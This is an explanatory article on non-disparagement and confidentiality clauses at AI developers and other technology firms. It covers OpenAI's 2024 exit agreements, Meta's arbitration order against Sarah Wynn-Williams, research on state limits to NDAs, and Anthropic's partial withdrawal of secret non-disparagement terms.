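# Non-disparagement and confidentiality terms at AI developers, and how they were revised

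## What do non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses forbid?

Many AI developers have asked their staff to sign agreements limiting what they may say about the company, both during and after their employment. The two main kinds are easy to confuse. A non-disparagement clause forbids saying negative things about the company, even if they are true or already public. A confidentiality clause, usually called an NDA (non-disclosure agreement), forbids revealing non-public information, whether flattering or damaging.

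Employers in other industries also use both kinds of clause. The clauses became a public issue in AI in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper (2024) of the news site Vox published exit papers from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They came up again in November 2026, when London staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, objected to a clause in their contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one of them told the *Washington Post* that the public deserves to hear about the harms of AI and that "often this is the only way that people find out".

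### One statement under two clauses

Suppose a former employee wants to say that the company cut a safety test short to release a model on time. If nobody outside the company knows this, both clauses forbid saying it. The non-disparagement clause applies because the fact is unflattering, and the confidentiality clause applies because it is not public. The confidentiality clause would also forbid revealing that the test had run for twice as long as planned, even though that would reflect well on the company.

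Now suppose a newspaper reports the shortened test. The confidentiality clause then restricts much less, though a former employee who confirms the story, or adds how many days the managers cut, still reveals something only insiders know. The non-disparagement clause restricts just as much as before, so sharing the article with the comment "this was reckless" could breach it.

| What the former employee says | Confidentiality clause | Non-disparagement clause |
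|---|---|---|
| The company cut a safety test short (not public) | Forbids | Forbids |
| The same, after a newspaper has reported it | Mostly permits | Forbids |
| The test ran for twice as long as planned (not public) | Forbids | Permits |
| The company's published safety policy is too weak | Permits | Forbids |

For someone with a safety concern, the confidentiality clause is probably the greater restriction. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to head research at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, commented on this under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post. Barnes argued that an NDA already prohibits any criticism based on what the critic saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause only matters for criticism based on public information. That is a little too strong, since a statement that breaches both promises gives the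 company two legal claims instead of one. But it fits what happened to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who declined to sign the exit agreement and so never made its non-disparagement promise. When Kokotajlo and other insiders went public with their worries in June 2024, they gave few specifics. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* drew a possible explanation from the group's open letter, which was that staff had signed agreements as a condition of working at the company. This is an inference, and perhaps they had little more to tell, but refusing the exit papers would not have freed Kokotajlo from promises made on joining.

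### Why a true statement can be a breach

Barnes did sign, and recalled assuming that the promise "didn't cover reasonable/factual criticism". People tend to think of defamation, where the speaker is liable only for a falsehood, but "disparaging" is a much wider word, according to the American employment law firm Ogletree. Courts have taken it to mean "anything that detracts or discredits", and many have held that a truthful statement can qualify. In one Georgia case, former employees had settled with their employer and promised to make no "disparaging or defamatory remarks". They then told others, accurately, that the authorities were investigating the company for insurance fraud. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the judgment against them.

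According to Ogletree, when a contract lists "disparage" next to "defame", courts are likely to conclude that the parties meant each word to add something. OpenAI's contract listed both. It covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to "any third party", but only if the departing employee made them "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". An honest critic could argue that they aimed to warn people, not to harm anyone's reputation. It is unclear whether a court would have accepted that argument, and Barnes later received legal advice that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable.

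Other promises in the same agreements can restrict speech less directly. Departing OpenAI employees also agreed not to "interfere" with the company's relationships with its employees, investors and suppliers. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treated this as a ban on almost anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, replied that it was only meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them. Hilton's reading seems more plausible as what the drafters intended, but a departing employee without a lawyer could hardly rely on it.

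Drafters can narrow any of these promises with a carve-out, which is wording that exempts certain statements, topics or recipients. A carve-out for truthful statements would have changed the result in the Georgia case. One for regulators would let the former employee in the example report the shortened test to a government agency, but not to a newspaper. The law also exempts some statements, whatever the contract says. A person who answers a subpoena is not liable for disparagement, and many countries recognise protected disclosures, which are reports that the law shields from retaliation or liability if they meet certain conditions. These conditions differ a good deal between the United States and Europe.

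### Where the promises sit, and what the signer gets

Some of these clauses are in the hiring contract, and the signer gets the job in return. Hiring contracts usually include confidentiality clauses for staff with access to important business information, according to *What is a confidentiality clause or agreement?* from the British consumer guide Legal Choices. They can also include non-disparagement clauses, which many DeepMind employees in London signed as a condition of employment. Some may also provide for garden leave, a paid period in which a departing employee may not work for a competitor. Garden leave doesn't restrict speech, but the employee usually stays on the payroll throughout and so has good reason to keep quiet for longer.

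A separation agreement is a contract signed on leaving a job, in which the employee usually gives up legal claims and makes other promises in return for severance pay. In a sample clause on the technology blog Global Nerdy, the employee agrees, "in exchange for the Severance", not to "defame or criticize" the company's services, business or integrity. The payment also has a legal purpose. A contract generally requires each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration. Leonhardt (2023), in *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs*, quotes a human-resources executive who says that this is why companies tie the promise to severance. A settlement works similarly, with the employer paying to end a dispute and the employee often agreeing to keep the details secret.

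Non-disparagement and confidentiality obligations are hardest to notice when they arise from the documents that govern a company's shares. Employees who accept equity on joining may also be agreeing to rules about what happens to that equity when they leave, including a duty to sign further documents they have not yet seen.

Some non-disparagement agreements are mutual, meaning the company and the departing employee each promise not to disparage the other. This sounds fairer, and the executive in Leonhardt's article recommends asking for it. Ogletree advises employers to be wary, because a company that makes this promise for its whole workforce could be liable for a remark by someone who has never heard of the agreement. Employers who agree often try to limit their promise to certain managers. Mutual agreements also keep information from the public, because neither party is free to give its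 account of why they parted.

A non-disparagement promise often has no end date, though the severance pay may last only a few months. OpenAI's clause ran for life, and so does the one in DeepMind's British contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Confidentiality clauses may also be open-ended, but they tend to stop covering information once it becomes public. A lifelong non-disparagement clause has no similar limit and also covers the company's future conduct, so someone who left in 2020 would be promising not to criticise a model that the company released in 2030.

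### What a company can do about a breach

The standard remedy is damages, a payment to compensate the company for its loss. Ogletree says a company can usually show fairly easily that a statement was disparaging, but it must also prove how much money the statement cost it, and a loss of reputation is hard to quantify. If it fails, and the contract makes the loser pay legal fees, the company may have to pay for both sides. Some contracts avoid the need to prove the loss by fixing the sum in advance. A court may refuse to enforce a sum that is too high, treating it as a penalty, and a sum that is too low limits what the company can recover. The company can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, which does not require it to quantify the harm.

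Under some contracts, a leaver who breaks the terms can also lose whatever they received for signing, such as severance. At OpenAI, they could lose all their equity, according to Piper's first report. The contract also made leavers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, so a leaver could in principle have owed more than they owned over a single critical blog post.

Many employment contracts send disputes to arbitration, where an arbitrator rather than a judge decides the case in private, so the public may never find out that a company has pursued a former employee. A company can also protect some information without a contract, because the law lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misuses it. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade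 Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are turning to such suits against competitors and former employees. The method behind a safety test might well be a trade secret, but the fact that managers stopped the test early is less likely to be one, because a competitor could do little with it.

Companies rarely go to court over disparagement. An employment lawyer in Leonhardt's article says that monitoring former staff and suing them usually costs more than it is worth, so the clause works mainly as a deterrent, and that companies tend to save enforcement for executives. The lawyer still tells people who sign to assume the employer is prepared to enforce the clause. The absence of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence of how much criticism a clause has prevented. A DeepMind employee said the purpose of the London clause, enforceable or not, was "to basically intimidate people".

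A company that changes its mind about a clause can issue a release, a formal statement that a person is no longer bound by it. (A departing employee's surrender of legal claims in a separation agreement is also called a release.) Or it can make a non-enforcement promise, a weaker assurance that it will not act on a clause that stays in the contract. Barnes received an email in which OpenAI said that it "does not intend to enforce" certain provisions. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties.

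### The promise not to mention the promise

A concealment clause forbids the signer to reveal the agreement's terms, or even its existence. Mild versions are common. The contract-software company Zuva quotes one from a case before the US labour board. It required the terms to be kept confidential but let the employee tell a spouse, consult lawyers and tax advisers, and answer a court. The corresponding sentence in OpenAI's contract named no exceptions. A departing employee would "now and forever" keep the terms "completely confidential" and disclose them to no one else. Strictly, this covers only the terms and the settlement amount, not the agreement's existence, but someone who says "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" has disclosed a term. Piper concluded that even acknowledging the NDA was a violation.

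These clauses harm people who judge a company by what its former employees say. Normally, it counts in a company's favour when people who know it well don't criticise it. Suppose ten former employees all know of a serious problem, and each, if free to talk, would independently have a 50% chance of speaking up. The chance that all ten would stay quiet is about one in a thousand, so their silence would be good reason to doubt that the problem exists. But if all ten have sold their right to criticise the company, they will stay quiet whatever they know, and their silence is no longer evidence. Listeners can discount it if they know about the contracts, but otherwise they will mistake it for strong evidence.

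*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and noted that some former OpenAI staff had moved into jobs evaluating AI models or advising on AI policy. Hilton objected that people in those jobs have their own reasons not to attack a company in public, and that some may never have noticed the clause. Both points are fair, and they also show how little an outsider can learn from any one person's silence, which might be due to tact, contentment or a contract. People who hold equity in a company can declare it as a conflict of interest, but those who have agreed to keep a non-disparagement clause secret can't declare it without breaking that agreement.

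### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pressured departing employees to accept these terms by threatening to take back their vested equity. Employees received much of their pay as equity, and assumed they would keep the vested part, which they had already earned by staying long enough. On leaving, they received a letter requiring them to sign a release of claims within 60 days to retain it. The release contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause and the concealment clause, and offered nothing in return except the equity they had already earned. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. The company told one employee who asked for two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". When another declined to sign and hired a lawyer, the company threatened instead to exclude them from future tender offers, which are occasional chances for a private company's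 shareholders to sell their shares. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Piper's first report appeared on May 17, 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Documents that Piper published on May 22 made it harder to believe that he had not known. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's equity, which gave the company broad powers to cancel that equity or block its sale. His signature does not prove that he had read those passages, but Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him of lying to employees about what he knew, in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025). Within a week of the first report, the company said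 it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it also wrote to former employees to release them from theirs, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

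## How common are these clauses in the technology industry, and why do employers want them?

OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity was unusual, but other technology companies also ask departing staff not to criticise them. It is hard to say how many, because the broadest figures combine non-disparagement agreements with confidentiality agreements. According to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*, from the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, most private-sector employers in the United States now use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements. The institute calls both kinds "NDAs", so a company that only asks its engineers to keep source code secret would presumably count towards that majority. Although the figure is decent evidence that confidentiality clauses are common, it is weak evidence of how many employers ask staff not to criticise them.

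In 2021 Business Insider reviewed 36 non-disclosure agreements that technology workers had shared with it. Some stated that the duty of confidentiality never ends. More than two-thirds of the workers weren't sure what their agreement stopped them from saying, or whether they were breaching it by showing it to a reporter. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*, a guide for people thinking of speaking out, recommends the review.

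The review can't show how often companies use any particular clause, because the workers chose to come forward. Those with a grievance or a strict contract may have been more willing to do so, and the most frightened probably stayed away. The review is more useful as evidence of how people understand what they have signed. If most of them can't tell what their contracts allow them to say, the cautious ones will say less than they could.

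Labour-board records are better evidence of prevalence, because they can show what a company offered to a whole group. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, laid off 7,511 employees in the United States between August 2022 and February 2023. It offered them extra severance pay and other benefits if they signed a separation agreement with non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported that 7,236 of them (96%) signed.

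In July 2024 Andrew Gollin, a judge at the National Labor Relations Board, found that these clauses broke federal labour law, applying a rule the board had adopted the year before. Meta's agreement included a savings clause, a general statement meant to preserve employees' legal rights, but Gollin held that it was not enough. According to the law firm LCW, Gollin also ordered Meta to post a notice that it would no longer enforce the two clauses.

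Twitter seems to have made a similar offer. Fortune (2023) reported that Lisa Bloom, a lawyer for 100 laid-off Twitter workers, said in February 2023 that the company's severance was conditional on a non-disparagement promise. Bloom was arguing for clients, so this is weaker evidence than the Meta record. Two companies are too few to show how common these clauses are across the industry, but they suggest that a technology company can put one into mass-layoff paperwork and expect nearly everyone to sign.

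Some large companies have promised exceptions. In 2022 Meta told its shareholders that it does not require employees to stay silent about harassment or discrimination, and does not enforce non-disparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful conduct at work. The statement is an exhibit to Sarah Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a former Facebook director's lawsuit against the company. Only months after making the statement, Meta began handing out the layoff agreements that Gollin found unlawful.

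Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its US separation and settlement agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing what they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or wage violations. Apple later made a similar commitment about unlawful conduct at work. These exceptions would give little protection to someone who wanted to raise concerns about an AI model, because releasing a model after too little testing is not harassment or a wage violation and may not be illegal.

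### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Wynn-Williams joined Facebook in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. The company fired her in August 2017 and then gave her a severance agreement in which she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company or its officers. The words "critical" and "detrimental" cover much more than ordinary disparagement, and her lawyers say the promise is stricter than the clause in the layoff agreements. An exception allowed good-faith opinions she gave during later work, but only if they were "not disparaging", so it added little. The agreement was mutual and required arbitration of disputes.

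Meta and Wynn-Williams give different accounts of what she stood to gain by signing, though both could be true. Meta says in court that she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), her lawyers say that she had to sign before she could claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses, which she had paid herself and which Meta has never repaid. They say that health cover for her and her two young children also depended on her signing.

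In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir accusing Facebook's leaders of sexual harassment, courting the Chinese government and targeting vulnerable teenagers with advertising. On March 6 Meta wrote to her publishers, threatening them with liability for defamation. The next day it applied for an emergency arbitration order based on her non-disparagement clause instead, so it did not have to prove that anything in the book was false.

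The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on March 11, the day the book came out. Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta had sent the notice to an email address she hadn't used in years. Gowen found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). On March 12 he ordered her to stop making disparaging, critical or detrimental comments about Meta and to retract those she had already made. He also ordered her to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to stop publishing it.

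Meta calls the book "divorced from reality", but Gowen did not rule on whether it was accurate. The book's publisher, Macmillan, pointed out in a statement to Fortune (2025) that the order "makes no reference to the claims within Careless People". The order restricted the author but not Macmillan, which had never signed the severance agreement, and the book went on to top the *New York Times* bestseller list. The same order would probably have kept the whole account from the public if a former employee had planned to publish it on a personal blog, without a separate publisher.

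Most of the following account comes from her own court filings. On March 31, 2025, Gowen refused to lift the order and suggested that it barred her from even informal discussions with legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified to a Senate subcommittee nine days later. In March 2026 Meta asked for sanctions over several events in Britain. She says she talked at them about subjects such as AI and internet regulation and never mentioned Meta or the book.

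A second arbitrator, who had taken over the case, accepted that she could speak about certain subjects within her expertise. But in April he warned that she would breach the order if she chose to appear anywhere she knew, or should have known, the book would be on sale, and her presence was likely to encourage sales. That May, she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. Meta asked for further penalties, citing press reports that sales of the book had risen afterwards.

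Meta is claiming a sum fixed in advance, $50,000, for each time Wynn-Williams breached the original non-disparagement clause, on top of other damages and her proceeds from the book. If an arbitrator counted a hundred passages in the book as separate breaches, the fixed sums alone would come to $5 million. For breaches of the order at public events, Meta has asked for $1,500 each, plus legal fees and her income from those events. The two claims have been somewhat confused in reports. In a parliamentary debate that Slashdot picked up in September 2025, the British MP Louise Haigh said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of the order. Meta said that month that she had not yet had to pay anything.

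In June 2026 she sued Meta in a federal court in California, asking it to lift the order and cancel the severance agreement. She argues that she signed under duress, that the order violates the First Amendment, and that a 2022 law lets people in sexual-harassment disputes refuse arbitration. She also says she relied on Meta's public promises, including the one to shareholders. Meta replied that its former employee was "trying to use the legal process to sell books" (Ortutay, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*, 2026).

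A judge heard arguments in August, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. In late November Wynn-Williams still could not discuss the book, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). That article, a summary of a *Guardian* report, mentioned no new ruling. In a London lecture that month, she argued that AI insiders need protection from NDAs because "The people who know are on the inside," and called for a ban that would also cover agreements already signed.

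Her case is not typical, since technology companies don't usually sue over breached NDAs, according to Peter Rukin, an employees' lawyer quoted in the Tech Worker Handbook. But one well-known case can deter many people who would never have faced a claim. The order also seems to have changed how she talks about subjects it doesn't cover. "So many times I go to say something and just... stop," she wrote in an essay quoted in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026). She said she could not commit to a September event on AI at the University of Michigan, although the arbitrator had accepted that she could discuss AI.

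### The case for the clauses, and who pays for them

Employers want these promises for understandable reasons. A company that pays to settle a dispute wants it to end, but without a non-disparagement clause, the same accusations could appear in a newspaper a month later. A former employee's account is one-sided, and the company may be unable to answer it without revealing private facts about other staff. Signers also get something in return. Meta's laid-off staff could refuse the larger severance package, but nearly all of them preferred it, clauses included, to leaving with less.

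However, a non-disparagement clause covers far more than an employer needs to protect itself against unfair accounts. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) points out that employers can already sue for defamation, but those cases are slow and expensive, and they rarely succeed against statements of opinion. Meta got its order five days after applying for it, whereas a defamation suit would probably have taken longer. Meta could move so quickly partly because nobody had to establish whether the book was true, which means a company can also use such a clause against accurate accusations.

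Even a mutual non-disparagement agreement can be one-sided in practice. While Meta was seeking the emergency order, its communications director, Andy Stone, posted that Wynn-Williams "was fired for poor performance and toxic behavior". She says this broke Meta's own promise not to disparage her. Whether or not an arbitrator agrees, the order stopped her and her lawyers from replying but did not restrict Meta.

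The argument that the company paid a fair price depends on how free the signer was to refuse. Someone who has just lost their job, and perhaps their health insurance, has little power to bargain over one paragraph of a contract. The 96% figure is equally consistent with people thinking carefully and happily selling their right to criticise, and with people needing the money and barely reading the clause. It does show that a company rarely has to offer much more than its standard package to get this promise from almost everyone.

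A voluntary agreement can still harm people outside it. Suppose a departing engineer knows of a defect that will cost the public $100 million if nobody fixes it, and that public criticism would cost the company $5 million. The engineer would gain nothing personally by speaking, so both sides benefit if the company pays $100,000 for silence, but the public loses a thousand times that amount. The company also has reason to offer more when the information is more damaging, so silence will often be easiest to buy where it does the most harm.

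Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, argue that NDAs harm two groups who had no say in the deal, an effect economists call an externality. Jobseekers can't find out which employers to avoid, and employers who treat their staff well find it harder to stand out from those who don't. Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*, extend the argument to the public, which needs to know how companies behave for decisions such as where to invest.

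This objection is weak when two colleagues fall out and one leaves with a settlement, because outsiders lose very little if neither talks about it. It is much stronger when the information concerns a product that millions of people use. That seems to me a better argument for carve-outs than for banning the clauses altogether. But carve-outs only help if people understand them, and most of the workers in the Business Insider review did not understand their own contracts. Employers might also pay less severance if they could no longer get silence in return, though it is unclear how much less.

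### What happened when states limited NDAs

Beginning in 2019, three American states barred companies from using NDAs to stop workers from talking about unlawful conduct. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) used these laws to test whether NDAs had been suppressing information. The paper compared changes in reviews on Glassdoor, where people anonymously review their employers, between these states and others. If NDAs had been keeping complaints off the site, reviews should have become more negative where the laws took effect.

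Average ratings fell by about 5%, and reviewers wrote more negative content. For a company rated 3.5 stars out of five, that is a little under a fifth of a star, which is small for one employer but large for an average across whole states. Workers also filed more complaints with federal agencies. People who wrote negative reviews became less likely to hide details about themselves, which suggests they feared retaliation less. The economists published a later version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

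The main weakness of the design is that, as Sockin and colleagues note, the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation for workers who speak out. Some of the extra criticism may have come from that protection. If so, a company that only deleted a clause from its contracts would see a smaller effect.

Two other studies of state limits on NDAs make it less likely that the laws simply released unfair criticism, as an employer could argue. One of them, *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025), found that the business press published more articles about the affected companies, especially on legal issues and social responsibility. The articles became more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. Investors would have had little reason to react that way if the articles had only repeated baseless complaints.

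The other study, an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that companies filled vacancies faster. If that holds up, it suggests that at least some of the complaints were about real problems that managers found easier to ignore while nobody could discuss them. It would also mean that employers as a group are not clearly better off with the clauses, even if each one prefers to have them.

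### How far the findings apply to AI laboratories

I expect these effects to run in the same direction at AI companies, with more people criticising when fewer have promised to stay silent. I am less sure that the 5% figure would apply, because it is an average over a very large number of employers and there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

The laws in these studies mainly freed people to talk about unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment, which an employee can describe without revealing technical information. A warning about an AI model usually depends on test results or internal plans, which a confidentiality clause would still cover. Dropping the non-disparagement clause might therefore release less information than the state laws did on Glassdoor.

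AI researchers also find it harder to stay anonymous. A warehouse worker who posts a bad review may be one of thousands who could have written it. If only six people worked on a safety test, a detailed complaint about it must have come from one of them, and managers may well guess which one. Former AI researchers may also hold valuable shares in the company or expect to work with the same people again, and both concerns remain after the company removes the clause.

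However, Holstead and colleagues saw the increase in news mostly among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. AI developers employ fewer people than the biggest American companies, but journalists follow them closely, and a single former employee who speaks out can get national coverage. At such a company, a few more people speaking up could matter more than a small change in the average review.

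## What had people leaving Anthropic signed, and what did the company withdraw?

Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements. Its terms were milder than OpenAI's, since it offered people extra money for signing and did not threaten the shares they had already earned. Critics still took the discovery seriously because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and it presents itself as more careful about safety than its competitors. In July 2024, Anthropic told everyone who had signed that they could disclose having done so, but it did not announce a general release from the promise not to disparage the company.

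Piper published OpenAI's agreements, but nobody appears to have published any of Anthropic's. The evidence about the wording of those agreements comes from people who signed or saw them, and from Anthropic's statements.

### The claim and the company's answer

About six weeks after Piper's report on OpenAI, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, made the first public claim about Anthropic's agreements. Citing private information, he said that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and had covered those agreements with NDAs. He said it had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive "to promise to never say anything bad about Anthropic", and never to tell anyone about the promise. Habryka knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public debate was about as bad as at OpenAI.

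Some replies seemed to contradict this. One current employee had just reread their contract and was fairly sure it contained no such agreement. Another reader pointed out that this shows little, because OpenAI's staff hadn't seen their exit terms before leaving. Someone who had left Anthropic in June 2023 wrote that the company had never offered them such an agreement. That is better evidence, but it shows only that Anthropic did not ask everyone to sign one.

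Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then replied on the forum that the company had included "standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements", and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, had since decided that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic. McCandlish was posting from a new, unverified account, but Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on Twitter in early July that this was Anthropic's official position.

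It is unclear how many people had signed. McCandlish called these "narrow cases", but Habryka objected that a default term in every severance agreement sounded like the opposite of narrow. Others replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off. If 100 people had left and 15 had received severance, only those 15 would have given up their right to criticise the company. Anthropic published no figures and did not say whether it also offered severance to people who resigned. Under the contracts outside the United States, employees made the promise when they joined, whether or not they ever received severance.

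Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 and later joined Google DeepMind, said they had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement on leaving, and that the company had later released them from it. Nanda did not think Anthropic had "acted that badly" and had no clear evidence that anyone else had signed such an agreement, but doubted that Habryka's claim was about Nanda's own. If that doubt is correct, at least two people had signed one.

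### Were the earlier agreements "unclear"?

McCandlish said that signatories were free to talk, and added in parentheses that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Much of the argument that followed was about this remark, which readers could easily take to mean that Anthropic had drafted the clauses badly and had never meant to keep them secret.

Habryka asked whether this was "a straightforward lie", having seen agreements that very clearly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement clause. Nanda had such an agreement too, and wrote that it was "very explicit" in forbidding any mention of its terms or even its existence. Nanda could see no way to misread it.

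McCandlish then made a partial concession in a second comment, writing, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." McCandlish added that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one, regardless of any earlier NDA, and that anyone with concerns about their agreement could email the HR department. Habryka asked for a plain confirmation that the company had asked employees to sign such agreements, but McCandlish did not post again.

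Habryka and Nanda seem to be right about the wording. Both had read at least one agreement and described an explicit ban, and the company did not reply by producing a vaguer one. It is less clear that anyone lied. McCandlish had called only some of the agreements unclear, which could be true even if others were explicit, and Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about the explicit version. Still, the first comment was misleading, and the second corrected it with a double negative that only people following the argument closely would have noticed.

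A commenter called aysja complained that the first reply had skipped both of Habryka's main points, the secrecy and the financial pressure to sign. The second comment addressed the secrecy but not the money. Anthropic has not disclosed how much it typically paid, so outsiders can't judge how hard the offer was to refuse.

One reader worried instead that Habryka's source might have broken a contract by passing on the information. The reader argued that people need to trust each other's promises to keep secrets, even when the secret belongs to a company they oppose. Habryka declined to say whether the source had broken a contract. The objection is reasonable for most secrets but weaker for a concealment clause. If every signatory had kept the promise, the public could have learned of it only if the company chose to disclose it, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy within days of the first public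 claim.

### The defence that the clauses were ordinary templates

A startup founder in the discussion argued that non-disparagement clauses and clauses keeping the agreement confidential are both standard. The founder had received severance templates from a leading Silicon Valley investor and a leading law firm, and each contained both clauses, as did the top three templates on Google. The founder had also asked Claude, which guessed that 70–80% of startups use the non-disparagement clause and 80–90% the confidentiality clause, but a chatbot's guess adds very little to the evidence from the templates.

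If the founder is right, Anthropic could have used these terms without meaning to silence critics. Companies keep severance terms confidential so that one departing employee can't find out what another received and demand the same. A confidentiality clause that covers the whole agreement also hides the non-disparagement promise as a side effect. People who wanted to stay free to criticise could also refuse to sign. They would lose perhaps a few weeks' or months' severance pay, which they had not already earned, whereas someone leaving OpenAI stood to lose all their equity.

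This explains much of it, but maybe not all. The law firm's template kept confidential "the terms and contents of this letter agreement" and the negotiations behind it. Nanda's agreement also kept its own existence confidential, so either Anthropic's lawyers had started from a stricter template or someone had wanted more secrecy than usual. A company that only wants to stop employees comparing payments can keep the amount secret while letting them mention the non-disparagement promise. Another commenter suggested a narrower contract, in which a dismissed employee is paid not to complain about the dismissal. The employee could tell others about the deal and could still criticise the company years later on the basis of public information.

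A commenter called kave thought the main question was whether anyone at Anthropic had deliberately chosen the clauses. If a lawyer had put them into a first draft unprompted and no employee had ever objected, kave thought the company had been careless, which would still be somewhat bad given the stakes of its work. It would be much worse if Anthropic's leaders had asked for the wording, or had insisted on keeping it when a departing employee wanted it removed.

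A later critic of the company reported something similar, that at least one employee had pushed back against the non-disparagement agreement and Anthropic had rejected the request. The critic did not name the employee or say who had refused, so this is fairly weak evidence, although a person in that position would have good reason to stay anonymous. If the account is true, the template defence may explain how the clause got into the agreement, but not why Anthropic kept it after an employee objected.

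The founder and Habryka were also partly answering different questions. For someone deciding whether to sign, it matters a great deal whether the company is offering new money or threatening equity the person already has, and Anthropic treated people much better than OpenAI did in this respect. That difference matters much less to outsiders judging the company, because a secret promise not to criticize it makes a former employee's silence just as misleading even if the deal was fair.

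### Who got permission to speak, and who got a release?

It would be too simple to say that Anthropic dropped its non-disparagement agreements. It took several steps, which helped different people.

| What Anthropic did | Whom it helped | What stayed in force |
|---|---|---|
| Let people say that they had signed | Everyone who had signed | The promise not to criticise |
| Promised not to enforce the clause against safety concerns | Everyone who had signed | The clause itself, including for other criticism |
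| Released a person from the whole non-disparagement promise | Nanda, and perhaps others | Any separate duty of confidentiality |
| Began removing the terms from its standard agreements | People who signed the new versions | Agreements that people had already signed |

Former employees can now reveal the agreement, which undoes the worst effect of the concealment clause because they can tell a journalist why they are silent. But they are not required to reveal it, and the permission does not let them make the criticism itself.

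The promise not to enforce the clause goes further, but only for safety. McCandlish's assurance clearly covers someone who signed in 2023 and now wants to say that Anthropic tests its models too little. It does not seem to cover a complaint that managers bully staff or that the company overcharges customers. A complaint that Anthropic lobbied against a safety law is somewhere in between, and a cautious person might keep quiet rather than find out how the company would classify it. Anyone who spoke up would also be relying on a forum comment to override a signed contract. A court might well hold Anthropic to a public assurance that people had relied on, but the former employee would bear the cost of testing that in court.

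Nanda saw this problem at once and asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the old agreements on matters other than safety. Nanda argued that if the company thought it wrong to ask future employees for this promise, it should surely want to release past ones too. That seems a good argument, and nobody from the company answered it in the discussion. Anthropic instead released Nanda from the entire non-disparagement agreement. Nanda took this as a good sign, but noted that the company's position on other former employees "remains unclear".

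Anthropic invited people with concerns to get in touch, so others may have obtained the same release privately. But a release that people have to request is less useful than one the company sends without being asked, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff. Some people will not have heard of the offer, and others may not want to tell a former employer that they are thinking of criticising it.

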